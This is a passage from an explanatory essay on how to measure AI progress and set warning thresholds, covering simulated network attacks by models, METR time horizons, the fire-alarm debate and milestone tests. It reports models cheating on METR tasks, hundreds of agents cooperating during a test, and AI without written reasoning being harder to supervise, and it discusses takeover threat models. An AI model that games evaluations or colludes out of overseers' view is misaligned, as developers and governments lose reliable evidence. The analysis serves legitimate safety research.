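Penalising imbalance is reasonable if we want to know whether a system is general, but it makes the score a worse guide to danger in a single field. As p falls, the generalised mean approaches the score of the system's weakest ability, and as p rises it approaches that of the strongest. GPT-5 scores 0% on its weakest ability and 100% on its strongest. Setting p to 0 would lower System X's score from 51% to 43% and leave System Y's at 80%. An attack requires only some of the ten abilities, so the weakest of those matters, and the weakest of all ten may be irrelevant.

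It would therefore be better to publish the whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to DeepMind's grid, propose to do this for ten mental faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system beat on each faculty. So far, they have profiled only hypothetical systems. They also want to measure a system's speed and its propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, separately from its abilities.

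Mitchell's doubt about a machine that passes the bar exam applies to a full profile too. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes how researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people. The ranking didn't match the models' ranking on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks.

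Some evidence does favour a single scale. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two studies which found that many of AI systems' abilities are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. If dangerous abilities also followed this pattern closely, a government could learn from experience that, say, serious hacking ability appears at a general score of about 60%, and set its threshold a little lower. But correlated abilities can still reach dangerous levels years apart, so the government would need a different threshold for each danger. A company could also disrupt the pattern by training a model especially hard on one skill.

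### Evidence from hacking, biology and persuasion

Hacking provides the best evidence that an AI system can become dangerous in one field before people agree that it is general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 computers in four sections of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The AI starts without login details and has to find weak points, steal passwords and move between computers until it reaches a protected database.

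Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step simulated attack. AISI reported in April 2026 that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

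Ten attempts are too few to show how much better one version is than another. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times or six times. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. With a 30% success rate, someone who attacked five similar networks would have an 83% chance of getting into at least one, and with a 60% success rate the chance would be 99%.

CyberScoop points out that AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, which is the main reason for caution. A real company may have staff who watch for intruders and could shut an attacker out halfway through. On the other hand, less careful developers may not be far behind. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, got as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Another downloadable model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse.

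The models that could do this had obvious gaps elsewhere. In early 2026, Todd judged the best AI systems to be worse than almost everyone at managing any task that takes more than a couple of days, such as having a bathroom decorated. They also often failed at simple web navigation and were easy to cheat when they ran a vending machine. Aguilera Briones notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5 don't meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it requires a model to match people across the whole range of abilities. A model can be judged "not AGI" on these grounds and still be very good at hacking.

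GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's danger threshold for hacking while people were still arguing about whether it was AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building tools to exploit software flaws, but only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking (see "Warning thresholds with a safety margin"), but its president, Greg Brockman, said only that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers doubted even that.

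Hacking ability may still depend on general ability. The models that got furthest in AISI's tests are general-purpose language models that can also write essays and do mathematics. Some breadth is probably necessary, since an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, make plans and recover from mistakes. So the evidence suggests that a system needs a good deal of generality to be a dangerous hacker, but much less than most definitions of AGI require.

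In biology, the evidence is more reassuring. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little relevant experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people with AI and five without it finished, which is too few to reveal much about small or even moderate effects. The result is statistically compatible with AI having doubled people's chances or halved them.

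The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with 2026 models. It tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much AI could help a trained biologist who lacked one piece of knowledge. Still, it illustrates that answering questions about biology is different from helping someone do it. A model can carry out every step of a hack itself, but a person in a laboratory may fail because of poor technique, however good the advice.

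Persuasion, like hacking, doesn't require physical abilities. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Many people wouldn't call these systems general. But it's unclear how dangerous this ability is, because persuading people to give to charity is much easier than persuading an official to hand over a password or a country to abandon an election. The danger may come mainly from scale, since an AI can talk to far more people at once than a canvasser can.

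### An average adult, copied a million times

A mind can also be general without being very dangerous. An average adult can hold a conversation, learn a new job, find their way around an unfamiliar city and cope with most of what happens in a day. By most standards they are more general than any AI before 2026, yet hardly anyone thinks one more average adult could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose someone could run that mind on a computer, copy it a million times, and make each copy think ten times as fast as a person. A full-time job takes about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a copy that never rested would do the work of about 42 full-time employees, and a million copies would do the work of 42 million. No copy would be more intelligent than the original, and each would get the same score on a test of general ability.

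More copies help most when a task can be split into many small pieces. A million average adults could read every email stolen from a large company, or phone a million pensioners at once and pretend to be from the bank. More copies also help when success is unlikely but possible. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of working, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. However, copies of one person will tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts won't be independent. And if nobody in the group knows enough to design a virus, making a million attempts doesn't help.

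But a system that matched an average adult could learn. At ten times human speed, one copy could do ten years of reading in a year, and whoever controlled the computer could then replace the other copies with copies of the new expert. Practical skills would take longer, because cells in a dish would still grow at their usual speed. The ability to store new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, would therefore make a large number of copies much more dangerous. Without it, each copy would have to start again from what the original knew.

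A million copies of one average adult mind might be more dangerous than a city of a million average adults. Most cities that size are harmless, partly because their residents want different things and report one another to the police. Copies of one mind might be more inclined to work together, as METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026 (see "Warning thresholds with a safety margin"). Armies are also made up mostly of average adults, and they can do enormous harm when they are well organised.

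The copies would also need access to the outside world. In a sealed computer, they could only talk to one another, but with internet connections and bank accounts, they could hire people to do whatever they couldn't do themselves. So danger depends on how many copies there are, how fast they run and what they can access, as well as how capable each one is.

This means a system can cross the danger threshold without any change in its abilities, perhaps because chips become cheaper or its owner buys more of them. A test of one copy at ordinary speed would miss this. AISI's results show a modest version of the effect. The Decoder reports that the models' success on "The Last Ones" keeps rising with the computing power they use, and hasn't levelled off even for the best models. AISI allows each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but a rich attacker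 could pay for more. A warning threshold should therefore specify a computing budget and a number of copies as well as a score.

### Which danger the test is for

Where to set the test depends on which danger worries people most. Some mainly fear harm in particular fields, such as a cyberattack on the power grid or an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Most of the current evidence supports this view, which doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own.

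On this view, a test has to distinguish systems that could do a particular kind of harm from systems that couldn't, and shouldn't be required to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. Testers should therefore examine each dangerous field separately and give the system the tools, money and human help that a real attacker would have. They could also set the warning at partial success. Opus 4.6 was completing half of the steps of "The Last Ones" on average when Mythos Preview first finished it, and a government with a threshold of 16 steps wouldn't have needed to wait for a complete attack. Timing remains a problem, because the most convincing test of an attack is still one that only a capable attacker can pass.

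Field-by-field tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A general measure might at least show that a system has become capable enough to justify looking for them.

Other people worry more that humanity could lose control of AI, and they think only a general and autonomous system could cause that. This fits Todd's view that narrower AI remains a tool. To take and keep power, a system would have to deal with whatever its opponents tried, perhaps for years, and any serious weakness would give them a chance. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that competent adults notice their weaknesses and compensate for them, as when a lazy student works harder after a bad mark. Current AI is worse at this and fails in less predictable ways. A system trying to run a country probably couldn't tolerate such failures, although an attacker who needs only one success can.

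If this view is right, a system's uneven abilities protect us for a while, and the test should concentrate on the weakest ones, such as remembering what it learned last month. The ordinary average would be a poor guide. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its average would rise by only three percentage points, but its score on Fourati's measure would rise substantially. The danger might also appear quite suddenly when a developer fixes the last important weakness, so a test that required every ability at once would give hardly any warning.

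However, an AI's weaknesses may not protect us for as long as this suggests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, developers already work around a model's lack of long-term memory by letting it reread a huge amount of text, though this will probably fail on tasks that take days or weeks. An AI could also get around its weaknesses by hiring people or working with systems that have different ones.

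The two views are closest on AI research. Todd thinks AI may be able to automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and he gives about a 25% chance that this happens before 2029. Such a system might be unable to organise a bathroom renovation, but it could help build a successor without that weakness. If he is right, people worried about losing control of AI should test for skill at AI research long before any system looks general.

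## Whether progress is gradual enough to leave a warning period

A government could test for the right danger and still get no useful warning. AI might go from failing the test to being dangerous within a few weeks, or people might see the result early enough but disagree about what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" is mostly about disagreement. His argument would apply even if AI improved slowly, so evidence of gradual progress can't fully answer it.

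### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stayed because they didn't want to look frightened. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

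His argument that no event will do this for AGI goes roughly as follows:

1. People usually recognise the signs of a breakthrough only in hindsight. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later.
2. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else judges by what they know themselves. By the time Enrico Fermi was about to start the first nuclear reactor in 1942, he could see that it would work. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.
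3. Any sign short of AGI is open to dispute, because people can say that the task was easier than it looked. (See "Tests that narrow systems can pass".)
4. Therefore, there will be no sign that everyone accepts, and people who wait for one will act too late.

In support of the third premise, Yudkowsky lists what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near. They would be convinced if they could see how to build it with their current tools, if they stopped finding their own work difficult, or if an AI really impressed them in conversation. Companies pay researchers to do things that are still difficult, so the work will feel hard until AGI arrives. Yudkowsky thought an AI that was impressive enough in conversation would already be AGI. Chatbots have since impressed many people without settling whether AGI is near, which supports his premise. But this sign also came earlier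 than he expected.

He also describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He was in the audience and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. Language models reached that level on Winograd schemas roughly when the two years ran out.

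Yudkowsky cared more about the silence that followed his question, which asked for the least impressive thing AI would be unable to do within two years. He thought that people who knew what AI would be unable to do in ten years should have had answers ready. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can be sure that some tasks are out of reach without knowing which is the least impressive, and answering well requires knowing almost exactly where the limit is. Still, the panel had sounded much more confident about the distant future than about the near future, when it should have been more confident about the near future.

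Yudkowsky expects plenty of evidence that AGI is approaching, and AlphaGo's win at Go changed some of his own estimates. But he denies that any of this evidence will make people agree that it is time to act. A test could therefore be highly diagnostic, come years before the danger, and still fail as an alarm because respected researchers kept explaining the result away. History since 2017 mostly fits this. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI has now passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and few people took this to mean that AGI was imminent. ChatGPT came closest to being an alarm, since its release drew much more attention to AI safety.

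He also makes the stronger claim that people will stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until AGI is very near. His examples are all cases in which experts were badly wrong, and he concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The examples show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence, but not that better measurements couldn't reduce the uncertainty.

### Whether people need an alarm

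In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) replies that even real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky thinks. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to pay or finish their meals before leaving. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help because they wake people up, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

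Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she doesn't think they do nothing until an alarm goes off. Usually, a few people worry early and put up with looking silly, others investigate, and concern spreads. Some chemists were already worried about the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence for their theory in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists' concern about recombinant DNA also started with a few people and grew despite opposition from colleagues. She can't identify a moment in either case when everyone suddenly agreed.

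Even if all of this is right, persuading people may take too long. The ozone layer thinned over many years, so scientists had time to do it. If AI goes from the first serious signs to the danger threshold in one year, the same process may not finish. Grace admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Someone decided how much smoke should set off the detector, and someone wrote the rule about leaving, long before there was any smoke. Writing such a rule doesn't make anyone look frightened. A government could likewise decide now what it will do when AI reaches a particular level, and then it wouldn't need everyone to agree about the danger on the day. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had proposed an alarm and said how much time it would leave and what people should start doing when it went off. AI companies' safety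 thresholds are partly an attempt to do that. (See "Warning thresholds with a safety margin".)

### Whether weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI progress would be gradual. He expects that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Many companies are trying to build useful AI, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to build and already worth having. Specifically, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

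If Christiano is right, people will see weaker systems before a dangerous one, so they don't have to recognise the dangerous system itself in time. An AI that can break into a small company's network will come before one that can shut down a country's power grid. But his argument gives no minimum time between them, so the weaker system could come three years or three weeks before the dangerous one.

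*The Problem*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, uses Go to argue that the gap between weak and superhuman performance can be short. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player after three days of training.

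But the jump looks smaller on a finer scale. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and by 2013 a program called Crazy Stone had beaten a professional who gave it a four-stone advantage. Anyone following the handicaps could see programs getting closer to professionals long before one won an even game. They couldn't tell from this whether the remaining gap would take three years or fifteen to close, and most experts overestimated the time.

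A similar dispute about language models began in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases used rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly with size.

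Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right. As that chance rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone who counted only complete answers would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden leap.

A better measure could give earlier warning, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but the leap can still be real. Some kinds of harm occur only if every step succeeds. If a cyberattack takes 32 steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 3% of attacks, and one that succeeds 98% of the time completes about 52%. The danger would appear suddenly even though the underlying skill grew gradually. People could anticipate it only by counting the steps a model completes, as the UK's AI Security Institute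 does in its simulated attacks.

### Measuring the length of tasks

Counting steps works for one kind of attack, but comparing models over many years requires a broader scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why single benchmarks don't provide one. AI soon gets nearly everything on a benchmark right, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

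Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

1. People do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

One way to write the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

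The table's figures from November 2025 on come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The older figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
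| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 80% figure is more useful to a manager deciding what to hand over without checking. A government worried about attackers should care about low success rates too. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon, its 20% horizon is about ten times the 50% horizon, or roughly 120 hours. METR has hardly any tasks of that length, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon might sometimes complete three weeks' work.

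The doubling time depends on the years and tasks that METR includes:

| Measurements used | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | about 7 months |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks | 131 days |
| The same, after a correction in March 2026 | 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158) |
| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, before the correction | 89 days |

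When METR introduced the 1.1 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. By the lead-time formula, an ability three doublings away would arrive in about 13 months if the doubling time is 129 days, or in 10 to 16 months across the whole interval for the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because recent progress was partly due to companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that share can't keep growing for long.

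### Time horizons and t-AGI

METR's scale resembles Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", which also rates a system by the time people are given to do the same work. Both replace a single AGI threshold with a series of levels. Calling a system a 1-minute AGI but not yet a 1-day AGI, as Ngo's version allows, is more informative than arguing about whether it is AGI.

A 12-hour time horizon does not make a model a 12-hour AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, whereas Ngo's definition requires a system to do most cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing patients or negotiating a contract. Time horizons therefore measure the length of the tasks a model can do, but leave out most of what makes it general. Measuring a separate horizon for each of many kinds of work would come closer to Ngo's idea, but METR would have to find people to do long tasks in every field.

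A scale has a clear advantage over a pass-or-fail test for warning because it lets forecasters find out early that they are wrong. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. If she had predicted only the date of AGI, she might not have learned for years that she was too cautious.

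### Where the measurements become unreliable

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the interval for its horizon runs from about five hours to more than 60. Lee concludes that we can't tell whether progress accelerated in early 2026 or only appeared to by chance.

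Cheating is a more serious problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. At a doubling time of 129 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 19 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three reliable. Earlier models also cheated, and METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

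The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. It also points out that METR's tasks are unlike most real work, because a computer can score them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have consequences.

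Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects using human time to measure difficulty. The measure does fail in some cases, since multiplying two long numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well it works for METR's tasks by reanalysing all 228 with a method that doesn't assume a steady relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in 2024 may have come from crossing the range where difficulty hardly increases.

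METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on the tasks requiring judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

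Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code, but this is much harder for work where experts disagree about what is good. Models' time horizon on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while their judgment improves slowly. If the danger requires good judgment, a warning based on METR's older chart would come too early. If it requires only long checkable tasks, as parts of hacking and AI research do, the warning would come closer to the right time.

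### Progress on real research

Companies' records of their own work are one way to see how far the benchmark is from practice. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own between March and October 2026. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. In October, agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March.

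Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI's real-world abilities are far below what METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He seems right about the size of the gap. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's figure for the early version of Mythos Preview was already 17 hours in the spring.

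Whether the gap is growing depends on which success rate we use. By the same rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Its 80% horizon, which Naam prefers, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curves are fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. But the pattern makes sense if agents are occasionally succeeding at much longer tasks while still failing at many short ones. That would be too unreliable for a company that wants dependable assistants, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success in ten.

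The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

### A steady index and sudden jumps

Combining many tests makes progress look smoother. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the published scores. Models can go from failing a single benchmark to nearly perfect scores in months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The index rises fairly steadily because, at any given time, models are just starting to succeed on some benchmarks while approaching the maximum score on others. By Epoch's figures, the best score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026.

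This steadiness comes partly from the method. The index is good for ranking models, but ten points may not mean the same increase in ability at 140 as at 160. A model that rises from 157 to 160 could gain the last skill it needs to cause great harm. A steady index is therefore evidence against sudden leaps in all abilities at once, but only weak evidence that any particular dangerous ability will develop gradually.

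The public index can also miss what is happening inside companies. From August 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to check the company's claim that its pace of progress had not yet doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is even less certain.

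According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, part of the evidence was a plot of the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

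This supports Yudkowsky's second premise. Outsiders had a good scale and were reading it correctly, but the best-informed people had newer data. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. METR warns that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the pace has doubled, a gap that people expected to last a year would last six months.

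Time horizons can jump too. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. People can check written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so a model that can do long tasks without it is harder to supervise. The time horizon without written reasoning had doubled about once a year since 2019 and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers' median forecast was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

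GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra did so well that the tests could barely measure it. An increase from three minutes to 15 is a little over two doublings, and an increase to 40 is nearly four. That would have taken two to four years on the old trend but took a few months, so seven years of steady progress on a well-defined scale had not ruled out a jump.

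### Setting an alarm on a scale

With a scale like METR's, people can agree that a model has a 20-hour horizon even if they disagree about what that means, including how dangerous the model is. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is ending or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed. Agreement on the measurement is enough for the kind of alarm Grace describes, if a government has already decided what to do at 20 hours.

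The government would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. If danger begins at 160 hours and the doubling time is four months, as in the earlier example, a 20-hour limit gives a year's warning. If the government acted only when METR's central estimate passed 20 hours, neither Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, nor Mythos Preview, at 17.4, would have led it to act. If it acted when the top of the interval passed 20 hours, it would have done so in February 2026 because of Opus 4.6.

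Acting on the top of the interval may seem too cautious, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 a month later would not have justified it. But a government that waited for a clearer result would have had to interpret the June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which put its horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours. Those figures range from safely under the limit to past the point where the danger was supposed to begin.

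## Single tasks proposed as intermediate tests

METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol make it appealing to use a test with a pass-or-fail result and no fitted curve, such as whether a robot can make coffee. Many people have proposed a task, or a short list of tasks, that AI should be able to do on the way to general intelligence. They usually explain why the task is hard, but few estimate how much time people would have after an AI passes.

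### What makes a good milestone

Steve Newman, a software engineer, gives four criteria in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*. A good milestone should:

- be clearly defined and easy to evaluate;
- indicate real impact on the economy and society;
- involve the ability people care about, not an easier substitute such as an exam;
- have no "degenerate" solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point.

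Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, poems and imagined conversations from 1984. Its credited author was Racter, a simple program that could produce grammatical sentences about a jackal watching a crow but had none of the abilities an author normally needs. If "an AI publishes a book" had been a milestone, AI would have reached it in 1984. Newman doubts that the book would have found a publisher if a person had written it.

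Newman prefers real work to exams because it is harder to do with a trick, but real work changes as AI improves. One of his proposed tests measures the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and a new AI can handle 300, for a score of 30%. People then use it to handle those 300, and its score on the remaining 700 is zero, although the AI is as good as before. He calls such milestones "self-polluting". One could instead count how many of the completed requests AI had handled, but that figure would lag behind and couldn't be used to assess a particular new model.

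Newman thinks only two of the milestones he considers meet his four criteria: acing the Putnam (a university mathematics contest) and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice because it is an exam, like the bar exam he warns against. None of his criteria covers timing, so a milestone could meet all four and still come a year after the danger began. Requiring economic impact makes that more likely.

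### Making coffee and getting a degree

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed a test similar to Newman's laundry test. A machine must enter an ordinary American home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, then work out which buttons to press. Most adults could do this easily, even though kitchens differ.

A company could still train a robot in thousands of kitchens only to make coffee, and the robot might pass without being able to make toast. A judge could prevent this by choosing the chore on the day, but the result would still depend on robotics, as it does with Metaculus's model racing car. No machine is widely accepted as having passed Wozniak's coffee test, yet AI models have already completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, so a pass would be a late warning of that kind of danger.

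Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, suggested a broader test, the robot college student, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and gets a degree. The variety of subjects would make this hard for a system with one skill. But a language model might get through an undemanding course, especially one with no laboratory work, because its training data already covered the material. Employers value a degree partly as evidence that a person can learn, but the model might earn one without learning anything at university.

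The main drawback is that a degree takes about four years. If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every four months, it will grow about 4,000-fold during the degree. Even if it doubles every seven months, it will grow more than 100-fold. Developers would have built more capable systems long before the one being tested graduated, so a government that wanted a warning would have to act on grades from the first term.

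### Making money and doing a job

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million in a few months by selling things online. The AI would have to find out what people want, design a product, get someone to manufacture it, and market it, with very little human help. Suleyman explicitly meant this as an intermediate test. He called what a passing system would have "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between the chatbots of the time and AGI.

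The restriction to selling things matters because otherwise a program could pass by gambling. At fair odds, the chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million is at most 10%. If seven people each let a program gamble this way, there would be up to a 52% chance that at least one would pass, and the public might hear only about the winner. Selling products also involves luck, since a mediocre product sometimes becomes a craze. Three passes in a row would be much better evidence, because a gambler would manage that only once in a thousand tries.

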